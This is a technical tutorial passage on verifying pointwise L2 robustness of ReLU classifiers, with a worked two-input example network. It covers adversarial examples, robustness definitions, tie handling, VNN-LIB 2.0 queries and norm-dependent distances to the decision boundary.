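# Pointwise robustness of ReLU neural networks in an L2 ball

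## ReLU classifiers, distances and small changes that flip a label

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. It is pointwise robust at an input if every other input within some chosen distance gets the same label. Researchers began studying this property because neural networks with excellent test accuracy can change their label when someone alters an image by an amount too small to see. Ideally, one could prove that no alteration up to a stated size changes the label a particular network gives a particular image.

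Two restrictions make that goal precise enough for exact answers. The networks contain only ReLU units, so each network is a piecewise linear function. Distance is measured in the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, so the inputs in question fill a ball.

### Scores, labels and margins

A feed-forward network sends its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector x it receives by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which gives the affine function Wx + b. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is one coordinate of such a layer. It is on when the number going into the ReLU is positive and off when that number is negative. The nonlinear function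 is essential because the whole network would be affine if an affine function replaced it, however many layers the network had, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out.

The last layer outputs one number per class. These numbers, called logits, have not been rescaled into probabilities. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) and most other work on the subject define the label as the class with the largest logit.

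Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits 3.1, 2.4 and -1.0, so it predicts class 1. The margin of class 1 over class 2 is 3.1 - 2.4 = 0.7, and over class 3 it is 4.1. A margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of one rival, so a network with ten classes has nine margins at every input. The prediction changes when any of them falls below zero. The inputs at which the top two logits are equal form the decision boundary.

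A margin is measured in units of score, so a large margin does not necessarily mean that the input is far from the boundary. For example, doubling all the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every margin but does not move the boundary. To convert a margin into a distance, one also has to know how fast the scores change as the input moves.

### Affine in pieces

A ReLU network with one hidden layer has output W2·ReLU(W1·x + b1) + b2. If we know which units are on, we can replace the ReLU with multiplication by a diagonal matrix D, which has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The output becomes W2·D·(W1·x + b1) + b2, which is affine in x, so its rate of change is constant wherever the same units are on. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) uses this example and calls the pattern of ones and zeros a mask. A linear inequality in x determines whether each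 unit is on, so the inputs that share a mask form a convex region with flat sides.

The same argument applies to deeper networks. Once the pattern of the first layer is fixed, the inputs to the second layer are affine in x, so the second layer's conditions are also linear inequalities, and so on up to the output. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves that ReLU networks represent exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, so every such function can also be written as a ReLU network.

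Here a linear region is a set of inputs on which the same ReLU units are active. Other papers define the term differently. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions, some based on the pattern of active units and others on the function the network computes. For one small network with six hidden units, these definitions give counts from three to seven.

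Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, treat a unit whose input is exactly zero as both on and off, so neighbouring regions both include the boundary between them. This is harmless because the two formulas agree there, and it is convenient for algorithms that compute robustness by moving from one region to the next.

### Three ways to measure a change

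If x0 is the original input and x the altered one, the change is the vector x - x0. For example, the change (0.3, -0.4) raises the first coordinate by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.4. A norm gives the size of that vector as a single number.

- The L1 norm adds the absolute values of the coordinates: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The L2 norm, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares: the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5.
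- The L-infinity norm, also called the max norm, keeps only the largest absolute value: 0.4.

The same change therefore has a different size in each of the three norms. A claim that a network tolerates changes "up to 0.45" would cover this change if size is measured in the L-infinity norm, but not if it is measured in either of the other two.

### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network can classify unseen photographs well and still misclassify a slightly altered image. This contradicted the expectation that the correct class keeps a high probability within a small radius epsilon of a training input. For a given image, they looked for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly was too hard, so they used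 an approximate optimiser. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. They named these images "adversarial examples".

A comparison with random noise explains why ordinary testing had missed the problem. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, one network with two hidden layers misclassified every image after adversarial changes that averaged 0.065 per pixel (as a root mean square). Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger disturbance, caused the same network no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images. Random sampling mostly misses the damaging directions because they are rare. The network used smooth sigmoid units, so these figures are not evidence about ReLU networks in particular.

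A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason to expect trouble in ReLU networks. It argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, raising each input that has a positive weight and lowering each input that has a negative one increases the score, and the increases add up across inputs. With weights of average absolute value 0.5 and a step of 0.01 per input, the score rises by only 0.01 for two inputs but by 3.92 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

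On this account, ReLU networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work on them. Goodfellow and colleagues derived an attack from the account that moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the training loss. With a step of 0.25 on MNIST, it made a maxout network, whose units generalise the ReLU, misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The success of an attack that needs so little computation is decent evidence for the linear account, though it does not rule out other causes. The account also does not imply that every network must be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a hidden layer can represent functions that resist these changes, but that ordinary training does not require it to learn one. Robustness therefore has to be checked for each network separately.

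In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, an adversarial example must lie close to the original input, belong to the same true class (the class a human would give it), and be misclassified although the original was not. The second condition excludes a change that really does turn a 3 into an 8. Pointwise robustness doesn't depend on the true class, only on whether the network gives nearby inputs the same label as x0.

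### Attacks and certificates

An attack searches for an input near x0 that the network labels differently. If it finds one, anyone can check the result by running the network on that input and measuring its distance from x0. That distance is an upper bound on the distance from x0 to the nearest change of label. If the attack fails, we may learn nothing about the network, because the search can miss such inputs even when they exist.

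Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) showed in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* that measuring robustness with a single attack can mislead. They retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used. The new network was more robust than the old one when tested with that optimiser, but not when tested with a second search method based on linear programming, because it had overfitted to the first attack. They raise the same objection to an earlier result by Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained a network on their own fast attack and found that its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but did not check whether a more precise search would do better.

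A certificate is a proof that no input in the ball gets a different label. Because the ball contains infinitely many inputs, the proof computes a lower bound on each margin that holds over the whole ball. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that if all these bounds are positive, no attack confined to the ball can succeed. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, calls this step an "infinite-to-finite" reduction, since a few inequalities about outputs establish a claim about every input in the ball.

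When a certificate fails, for example because the lower bound on the margin is -0.2, the label may change somewhere in the ball, or the bound may just be too loose. The verifiers in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* therefore have three possible answers: robustness proved, a counterexample found, or inconclusive.

### The example network

A network with two inputs is small enough for all of this to be visible on paper. Its input is a point (x1, x2) in the plane, and it has two hidden units:

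h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)

The two scores are

f1 = 2 - h1 - h2
f2 = 0

The second score is always zero, so the margin of class 1 over class 2 is f1. The fixed input is x0 = (0, 0.5). There, x1 + x2 = 0.5, so h1 = 0.5, and x1 - x2 = -0.5, so the second unit is off and h2 = 0. The scores are 1.5 and 0, so the network assigns class 1 with a margin of 1.5.

Two units that can each be on or off allow four patterns, and in this network all four occur:

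- Both units are on where x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 are both at least zero, which is the same as x1 being at least |x2|. Here h1 + h2 = 2·x1, and the margin is 2 - 2·x1.
- Only h1 is on where x2 is at least |x1|. The margin is 2 - x1 - x2. The input x0 lies here.
- Only h2 is on where -x2 is at least |x1|. The margin is 2 - x1 + x2.
- Both units are off where -x1 is at least |x2|. The margin is the constant 2.

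The diagonals x2 = x1 and x2 = -x1 cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges. In the order of the list, these are the right, top, bottom and left wedges. The point x0 is in the top wedge, half a unit above the origin.

The decision boundary consists of the points in each wedge where that wedge's margin is zero. In the right wedge, 2 - 2·x1 = 0 gives x1 = 1, and |x2| is at most 1 there, so the boundary is the vertical segment from (1, -1) to (1, 1). In the top wedge, it is the ray along x1 + x2 = 2 that starts at (1, 1) and goes up and to the left through (0, 2) and (-1, 3). In the bottom wedge, it is the mirror image, a ray along x1 - x2 = 2 that starts at (1, -1) and passes through (0, -2). The left wedge has no boundary points because the margin is 2 throughout.

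The three pieces form a continuous line with corners only on the diagonals, where a unit switches. Class 1 lies to the left of the line and class 2 to the right. The class 1 region looks like an arrowhead pointing right, with its tip cut off by the vertical segment at x1 = 1. If extended, the two rays would meet at (2, 0). The region is convex, which makes this example easier than most. In larger networks, the set of inputs with one label is a union of many convex, flat-sided pieces and may not itself be convex.

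Moving straight to the right from x0 shows why the pieces matter. At the point (t, 0.5), the margin is 1.5 - t until t = 0.5, where the path crosses a diagonal and the second unit becomes active. From there the margin is 2 - 2t, which falls twice as fast and reaches zero at t = 1 instead of the t = 1.5 that the first formula predicts. At (1.1, 0.5) the first score is -0.2 and the network assigns class 2, so a change of L2 size 1.1 is enough to flip the label.

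## Stating the property precisely

Let F(x) be the class that the network assigns to an input x, let X be the set of allowed inputs, and let ||v|| be the L2 norm of a vector v. The network is epsilon-robust at x0 if

for every x in X with ||x - x0|| ≤ epsilon, F(x) = F(x0).

Because of the words "for every", a single input in the ball with a different class refutes the property.

A network that is robust at x0 for one epsilon is also robust there for every smaller epsilon, since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Each x0 therefore has a single threshold, the robustness radius:

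rho = inf { ||x - x0|| : x in X and F(x) ≠ F(x0) }.

The infimum (inf) of a set of numbers is the largest number that none of them falls below. If the set has a smallest member, that is the infimum, but some sets have no smallest member. In the example network, the nearest decision boundary point to x0 = (0, 0.5) is (1, 0.5), at distance 1. If class 1 wins ties, this point gets class 1, while points just to its right get class 2, at distances of 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on from x0. So no class 2 input is nearest to x0, but the infimum of the distances is 1. If no allowed input has a different class, the set of distances is empty and rho is infinite by convention.

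The network is robust for every epsilon below rho and not robust for any epsilon above it. At epsilon = rho, robustness depends on how the definition treats ties.

### From the smallest change to the robustness radius

The radius goes back to the optimisation problem of Szegedy and colleagues, which for a chosen wrong label l was to

minimise ||r||_2 subject to F(x0 + r) = l, with every coordinate of x0 + r between 0 and 1.

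The robustness radius at x0, for inputs in the box [0,1]^m, is the smallest L2 norm |r| of any perturbation r that keeps x0 + r in the box and changes the network's label from F(x0) to some other label l. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" approximated the smallest perturbation for a given l by minimising c|r| plus the training loss for label l at x0 + r, and searching over the weight c.

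Later papers disagree about which norm this was. Bastani and colleagues describe it as the L-infinity norm, and *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) uses the same norm in its formula for the problem. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) restates the problem with the squared L2 distance. The norm in the original constrained problem has a subscript 2, so Carlini and Wagner are right. The second formula has no subscript on |r|, which may have caused the misreading. The choice of norm affects the radius, which at x0 in the example network is 1 in the L2 norm and 0.75 in the L-infinity norm.

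Bastani and colleagues restated the search problem as a property of the network. They call a classifier (x, epsilon)-robust if every input within L-infinity distance epsilon of x has the same label as x, and they define the "pointwise robustness" at x as the infimum of the epsilons for which this fails. (They call it the minimum in their prose, but their formula uses the infimum.) This equals the distance given by the formula above when both use the same norm, because, ignoring ties at the edge, the property fails at epsilon exactly when some differently labelled input lies within epsilon of x.

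They then split the problem by target label, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, and take the smallest result. To save time, their algorithm tries only the label with the second-highest score, so it can miss the nearest change of class. For example, a network with affine scores might have margins of 0.7 over the runner-up and 4.1 over a third class. If the first margin can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, it reaches zero at distance 1.4. If the second can fall by 5 per unit, it reaches zero at 0.82. The algorithm would return 1.4, which is only an upper bound on the radius.

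Jordan and colleagues extended the definition to every Lp norm with p ≥ 1, including L1, L2 and L-infinity. The definition at the start of this section is theirs with p = 2 and the allowed inputs written out. They also describe the radius as the distance to the decision boundary, and the two are nearly always equal.

### What has to stay the same

"The output does not change" can mean several things. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions that different training methods aim for, explicitly or implicitly. Each definition sets a condition that every x in the ball around x0 must satisfy. The last column applies that condition to the example network with a closed ball of radius 1, which includes the points at distance exactly 1.

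| Definition | Demand on every x in the ball | Example network, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The reference class has the largest score | Holds, except for the tie at (1, 0.5) |
| Standard robustness | The score vector moves by at most delta | Holds if delta is at least 1.5 |
| Lipschitz robustness | The score vector moves by at most L times the distance from x to x0 | Holds if L is at least 1.5 |
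| Strong classification robustness | The probability of the reference class exceeds a threshold eta | Fails for eta = 0.52 |

The scores in the example change as soon as the input moves, so standard robustness with delta = 0 fails in every ball. At (0.1, 0.5), for instance, the first score has dropped from 1.5 to 1.4. But the class stays the same up to distance 1. At (1, 0.5), the first score has dropped by 1.5 over a distance of 1. No other point in the ball has a larger drop or a larger ratio of change to distance, which explains the two entries of 1.5.

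Lipschitz robustness in this sense compares each x only with x0, whereas the Lipschitz constant of a function compares every pair of inputs. The example network's Lipschitz constant on the same ball is 2, because the first score falls from 0.4 to 0.2 between (0.8, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5).

The fourth definition uses probabilities, which the softmax function computes by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. At x0 the scores 1.5 and 0 become probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The first probability exceeds 0.52 only when the first score exceeds 0.08, and to the right of x0 the score falls to 0.08 at (0.96, 0.5). So strong classification robustness holds for radii below 0.96, which is slightly less than the radius at which the class changes.

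Casadio and colleagues prove two implications:

- Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with delta = epsilon·L. The converse fails. Standard robustness allows the scores to jump by delta at a tiny distance from x0, and no fixed L permits that at every distance.
- Strong classification robustness with eta above 0.5 implies classification robustness, since no rival can have more than half of the probability as well. With a lower threshold it does not. If eta is 0.35, probabilities of 0.40 for the reference class and 0.45 for a rival satisfy the demand although the rival wins.

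Standard robustness guarantees that the class stays the same only if delta is small compared with the margins. When the score vector moves by an L2 distance of at most delta, the difference between any two of its coordinates changes by at most the square root of 2 times delta. If the smallest margin is 0.7, a delta below 0.49 is therefore small enough to guarantee the same class, but a larger delta may not be. Conversely, the class can stay the same even when the scores change a lot.

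Experiments by Casadio and colleagues show that the definitions can give very different results on the same network. They trained small ReLU networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and used the verifier Marabou to measure the share of test images that satisfied each definition. A network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness on 100% of the images and classification robustness on 34%. A network with ordinary training satisfied them on 0.5% and 1.5%, so its class was stable on more images than its scores were. None of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image. Wrong predictions may account for part of the gap between 100% and 34%, because their definition of classification robustness uses the true label.

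Classification robustness directly expresses a guarantee about decisions. The other three definitions exist largely for training, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. The class with the largest score doesn't, and Casadio and colleagues explain that a training method based on logical constraints used strong classification robustness as a substitute. For verification, the definitions are more closely related than they appear. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that under L-infinity distance, a question about the standard robustness of a ReLU network can be efficiently converted into one about the classification robustness of a modified network, and vice versa.

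### Predicted label or true label

The definition at the start of this section compares F(x) with F(x0), the label the network predicts for x0. Casadio and colleagues instead define classification robustness using the dataset label y. The two definitions agree when the network classifies x0 correctly. When it misclassifies x0, the version with y fails for every epsilon, even zero, because x0 is in the ball.

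Suppose the true label of x0 = (0, 0.5) in the example network is class 2. The network predicts class 1 at x0 and after every change smaller than 1, so it is robust at x0 with a radius of 1 but wrong throughout the ball. A certificate for the predicted label would be valid, and would prove that no change smaller than 1 can correct the prediction.

For training, Casadio and colleagues recommend comparing with the network's current output, so that one part of the objective measures accuracy and the other measures robustness. Comparing with the true label would penalise a network that is robust around a wrong prediction. The true-label version is more useful for covering accuracy and robustness in one statement.

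Wurm formally distinguishes the two versions. In one, every point in the ball must have a label j named in the specification. In the other, all points in the ball must share some label, which can only be F(x0) because x0 is in the ball. For a ReLU network with rational weights, running the network once on x0 in exact arithmetic finds this label. Wurm points out that for some other activation functions, a computer may be unable to determine exactly which score is largest, which makes even finding the reference label a problem.

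### Ties and the edge of the ball

At (1, 0.5) both scores of the example network are 0, so the two classes tie. The open ball of radius 1, which contains the points at distance less than 1 from its center, excludes this point, and the network assigns class 1 to every point in it. The closed ball includes the tied point, so the network is robust on it at epsilon = 1 if ties go to class 1 but not if they go to class 2.

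Usually a tie matters only at one exact value of epsilon, but a ReLU network can have ties over a whole region. One example is a network with a single input x that scores class 1 as ReLU(x) and class 2 as 0. At x0 = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, so the class is 1. For every x ≤ 0 both scores are zero. If ties go to class 1, no input gets class 2, so the radius at x0 is infinite. If ties go to class 2, the radius is 1. The distance from x0 to the decision boundary is 1 in both cases, so it can differ from the distance to the nearest input with a different class.

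Published formulations treat ties differently. Bastani and colleagues encode "x has label l" as the condition that the score of l is at least as large as every other score, so a tied input satisfies the condition for two labels at once. In *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, an input has a label only if that label's score is strictly greater than every other score, so a tied input has no label and counts as a failure.

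The strict version doesn't depend on which class the software returns for a tie, and it matches the positive lower bounds on the margins that certificates usually prove. Its radius is the infimum of the distances from the center of the ball to allowed inputs at which some margin is zero or negative. If X is closed and contains such an input, a nearest one exists, so the infimum is a minimum.

A verifier may check a non-strict version of a strict specification. According to its manual, CAISAR, a platform that passes specifications to several verifiers, replaces strict inequalities with non-strict ones because Marabou, PyRAT and alpha-beta-CROWN do not accept strict ones. The manual acknowledges that this is incorrect in general but describes it as common practice. The effect depends on where the replacement happens. In a search for a counterexample, changing "the rival's score is greater"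 to "the rival's score is at least as large" makes ties count as counterexamples. A proof that none exists remains valid, but a reported counterexample may be only a tie.

### Restricting the inputs

Many points in an L2 ball around an image are not valid images, because some coordinate is below 0 or above 1. The box constraint of Szegedy and colleagues excludes them. In the Vehicle tutorial, the property is that if the change is at most epsilon and the changed image is valid, then the network must give it the right label.

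In the example network, suppose x1 cannot exceed 0.9. This excludes the whole vertical boundary segment at x1 = 1, including the nearest boundary point, (1, 0.5). The nearest remaining boundary point is (0.75, 1.25), on the upper ray x1 + x2 = 2. The step from x0 to this point is (0.75, 0.75), which has length 0.75√2, or about 1.061. The radius rises from 1 to about 1.061, although the network is unchanged.

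If x2 must also stay between -1 and 1, x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 cannot exceed 1.9. No allowed input reaches class 2, so the radius is infinite.

Shrinking the set X of allowed inputs never lowers the robustness radius, because it cannot introduce new adversarial examples. A certificate for the whole ball therefore also holds for the part of the ball inside X. A certificate that relies on the restriction to X does not cover inputs outside X, which the deployed system may accept if, for example, a preprocessing step produces values slightly above 1. An adversarial example outside X does not refute a property restricted to X.

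The restriction adds little mathematical difficulty when the allowed set is bounded and convex with flat sides, like the box of valid images. Jordan and colleagues prove that the linear regions of a ReLU network, cut down to any such set, still fit together along common faces, as their algorithm requires.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Epsilon-robustness is required at a chosen input x0 rather than at every allowed input because the stronger requirement rules out any useful classifier. On a connected set of inputs, for any epsilon above zero, only a classifier that gives every input the same label is epsilon-robust everywhere.

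To see why, suppose first that X contains the straight segment between two inputs a and b with different labels. The midpoint's label differs from that of a or b, so one half of the segment has endpoints with different labels. Repeating this on that half, we get after k steps two inputs with different labels at a distance of ||a - b|| / 2^k. Each has a robustness radius no larger than this distance, which goes to zero as k grows.

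In the example network, let a = (0, 0.5) with class 1 and b = (1.5, 0.5) with class 2. The midpoint (0.75, 0.5) has class 1, so the class changes between it and b. The next midpoint, (1.125, 0.5), has class 2, and the one after that, (0.9375, 0.5), has class 1. After three steps, the last two midpoints have different classes and are 0.1875 apart. After ten steps, the distance is below 0.0015.

The argument assumes nothing about the network, not even that its scores are continuous. If X is connected but does not contain the straight segment from a to b, a chain of allowed inputs with arbitrarily short steps still leads from a to b, and the label must change at some step.

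The set of allowed inputs must be connected for this to hold, though. Suppose the allowed inputs of the example network are the points within 0.25 of (0, 0) and the points within 0.25 of (2, 0). The network assigns class 1 to every point in the first group and class 2 to every point in the second. The groups are 1.5 apart, so every allowed input has a radius of at least 1.5. Digital images are another exception, but a less useful one. If each pixel is a multiple of 1/255, two different images are at least 1/255 apart, so every classifier is robust at every image for any epsilon smaller than that.

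Inputs with small radii are not necessarily a defect. Any classifier that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 has to change its output somewhere between them, and Casadio and colleagues note that a dataset may itself contain "uncertain" images whose class ideally should change under a small perturbation. The property is stated for a fixed x0 because the aim is to check whether the inputs that matter lie far enough from the points where the output changes.

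The radius at x0 also gives a lower bound on the radius at nearby inputs. If the radius at x0 is rho, then by the triangle inequality, an input at distance d < rho from x0 has a radius of at least rho - d. In the example, (0.3, 0.9) is 0.5 away from x0, so its radius is at least 0.5, and the actual value is 0.566.

### Writing the property for a verification tool

Verification tools look for a counterexample, so their specifications state the negation of robustness, that some allowed input in the ball has a different class. If no such input exists, the specification is unsatisfiable and the network is robust. The standard language for these specifications is VNN-LIB, which the annual verification competition VNN-COMP uses with ONNX, a file format for the networks. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB came out in December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*).

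This version can express an L2 ball. Its grammar, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out, allows the product of any two arithmetic expressions of the same type, including two variables. It has no square root, but none is necessary, because ||x - x0|| ≤ epsilon is equivalent to a bound of epsilon squared on the sum of squared differences. After a line that gives the version, the query for the example network with epsilon = 1 is:

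```
(declare-network net
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0])
               (* (- X[1] 0.5) (- X[1] 0.5)))
            1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] and X[1] are x1 and x2, and Y[0] and Y[1] are the two scores. The first assertion restricts the input to the closed ball of radius 1 around (0, 0.5). The second describes a failure, in which class 2 scores at least as high as class 1.

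Only the tied point (1, 0.5) satisfies both assertions. Replacing "<=" with "<" in the last line stops ties from counting as failures and makes the query unsatisfiable. Keeping "<=" but adding the assertion that X[0] is at most 0.9 also makes it unsatisfiable. The index of Y[0] in the last line is the reference label, and whoever writes the query has to decide whether to take it from the network's prediction or from the dataset. With more than two classes, the last assertion becomes an "or" with one inequality for each rival class.

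It is less clear whether version 1.0 could express the ball. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as a subset of a language for linear arithmetic, which excludes products of two variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists nonlinear operations among the things that version 2.0 handles and version 1.0 does not. Roy and colleagues, however, write that both versions provide the same arithmetic operations. The accounts may differ because linear arithmetic also has a multiplication sign, but only for multiplying a variable by a constant. Since version 1.0 had no formal grammar, tools differed in what they accepted, and nobody could rely on a quadratic constraint working.

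Even in version 2.0, a verifier may be unable to process a valid query. Roy and colleagues made support for nonlinear arithmetic optional, and a standard command lets each tool report what it supports. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports, and its sample search selects verifiers by "POLY" arithmetic, presumably polynomial. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification, but tools fell back to version 1.0 when they encountered unsupported constructs. The Vehicle tutorial sets Euclidean distance as an exercise and warns that Marabou, which works with linear real arithmetic, may not be able to handle the result.

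Theory only partly explains this. For the L1 and L-infinity norms, where the ball has flat sides, Wurm proves that every failure of robustness in a ReLU network has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Listing which units are active reduces the problem to a system of linear inequalities. Wurm notes that this argument does not extend to L2, where one constraint is quadratic, but this does not prove that L2 is much harder. Once the active units are fixed, finding the nearest point is a quadratic program with linear constraints, and Jordan and colleagues solve programs of this kind.

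A purely linear tool can check a box that encloses the L2 ball, and if the box is safe, so is the ball. In the example network, the square of half-width epsilon around x0 has a corner at (epsilon, 0.5 + epsilon), which reaches the decision boundary when epsilon is 0.75. This method can therefore certify L2 balls only up to a radius of 0.75, although the true radius is 1.

The word "real" in the query is also a choice. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation, whereas many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues defined "real" to explicitly permit this, while acknowledging that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. If the query uses a floating-point type such as float32 instead, it concerns the rounded computation. The sum of squares in the first assertion then also follows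 the rules for that type, so rounding can slightly shift the edge of the ball.

Rounding also affects how one checks a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the required constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make a robust instance count as non-robust, so that two contradictory answers both counted as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output constraints hold only within 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not count the result against a tool that claimed a proof.

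The affected zone can be very small. In the example network, every point in the ball of radius 0.99999 has class 1. At (0.99996, 0.5), which lies inside the ball, the scores are 0.00008 and 0. A tool that submitted this point as a counterexample would receive full points because the point falls within the tolerance, even though no counterexample exists in exact arithmetic.

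## Choosing the norm

The example network's robustness radius at x0 = (0, 0.5) is smaller in L-infinity than in L2 because the two norms measure the size of a change differently.

### What each ball contains

The norm sets the trade-off between how many input values may change and how much each may change. If k values all change by the same amount, a ball of radius epsilon allows a change of at most epsilon in L-infinity, epsilon/√k in L2 and epsilon/k in L1.

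CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3072 input values. For such an image and a radius of 1, the largest equal change is:

| Norm | One value changes | 100 values change | All 3072 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An L-infinity ball limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels change (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018). With a small radius, it models a faint change to the whole image. An L1 ball suits a large change to a few values, because small changes to many values quickly add up to the radius. An L2 ball is in between. It limits the sum of the squared changes, which an attacker can concentrate in one value or spread thinly over all of them.

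Because the balls differ so much, papers use a different radius for each norm. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses radii of 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity. None of these balls contains another. The L1 ball allows two values to change from 0 to 1, the L2 ball allows one value to change by 0.1 or every value by 0.0018, and the L-infinity ball allows every value to change by 0.0078.

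Robustness in one of these balls is poor evidence of robustness in another. Croce and Hein attacked ordinarily trained networks on four datasets, and none of the adversarial examples from the L1 attack lay in the L-infinity ball, nor did any from the L-infinity attack lie in the L1 ball. Certified robustness also transfers poorly between norms. One MNIST network, trained for certified robustness in L-infinity, had a certified error of at most 4.4% at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. At an L2 radius of 0.3, the verifier could not certify any of the 1,000 test images. L2 attacks produced an error of only 2.8%, so most of those images may still be robust.

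### The distance to a flat boundary

Inside one linear region, each margin is an affine function m(x) = w·x + b with gradient w. Moving the input from x0 to x0 + v within the region changes the margin from m(x0) to m(x0) + w·v, so x0 + v is on the decision boundary when w·v = -m(x0).

Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve:

|w·v| ≤ ||w||_q · ||v||_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

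The norm with subscript q is the dual of the norm with subscript p. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other. Any v that reaches the boundary therefore has ||v||_p ≥ m(x0) / ||w||_q. For each norm some change attains equality, so the distance in the p-norm is

m(x0) / ||w||_q,

the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, prove the formula in this way. Rescaling the last layer multiplies the margin and the gradient alike, so the distance stays the same.

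The shortest change looks different in each norm:

- In L2 it points straight against the gradient: v = -m(x0)·w / ||w||_2².
- In L-infinity every coordinate with a nonzero weight moves by the same amount, m(x0) / ||w||_1, against the sign of its weight. The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves pixels in this pattern.
- In L1 the whole change can go into the single coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

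The example network has three boundary pieces, each with its own affine formula for the margin. The second column gives each formula's value at x0. This value is the network's actual margin only for the upper ray, since x0 lies in the top wedge.

| Piece | Value at x0 | Gradient | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper ray, x1 + x2 = 2 | 1.5 | (-1, -1) | 1.5 | 1.061 | 0.75 |
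| Vertical segment, x1 = 1 | 2 | (-2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower ray, x1 - x2 = 2 | 2.5 | (-1, 1) | 2.5 | 1.768 | 1.25 |

The smallest entries in the last three columns, 1, 1 and 0.75, are the robustness radii at x0. The formula gives the distance to an entire line, but each piece is only part of a line, so one has to check that the nearest point lies on the piece. The nearest point is (1, 0.5) for the vertical segment and (0.75, 1.25) for the upper ray in L-infinity, and both lie on their pieces. For the lower ray in L2, the nearest point of the line is (1.25, -0.75), which is not on the ray. The true distance to the ray is 1.80, to the corner at (1, -1), but this doesn't affect the minimum.

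The nearest counterexample in L-infinity lies on a different piece of the boundary from the nearest one in L2. An L-infinity step of 0.75 can raise both coordinates by 0.75, which raises x1 + x2 by 1.5. In L2, the change in the second coordinate adds to the length of the step, making it 1.061, and moving straight to the right reaches the boundary in a shorter distance.

Croce and colleagues turn the formula into a certificate that uses only the linear region around x0. They compute the distances to the nearest edge of the region and to the nearest decision hyperplane, using the affine formula that holds there. The smaller distance is the exact radius if the decision hyperplane is nearer, and a lower bound if the edge is nearer, since the network is affine and the class stays the same up to the edge. In the example, the nearest edge is a diagonal at an L2 distance of 0.5/√2 = 0.354, so the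 method certifies 0.354, about a third of the true radius. Ordinary training usually leaves the linear regions small, which makes these bounds weak, so Croce and colleagues train networks to have larger regions.

### Converting a certificate to another norm

For any change v with n coordinates,

||v||_inf ≤ ||v||_2 ≤ ||v||_1.

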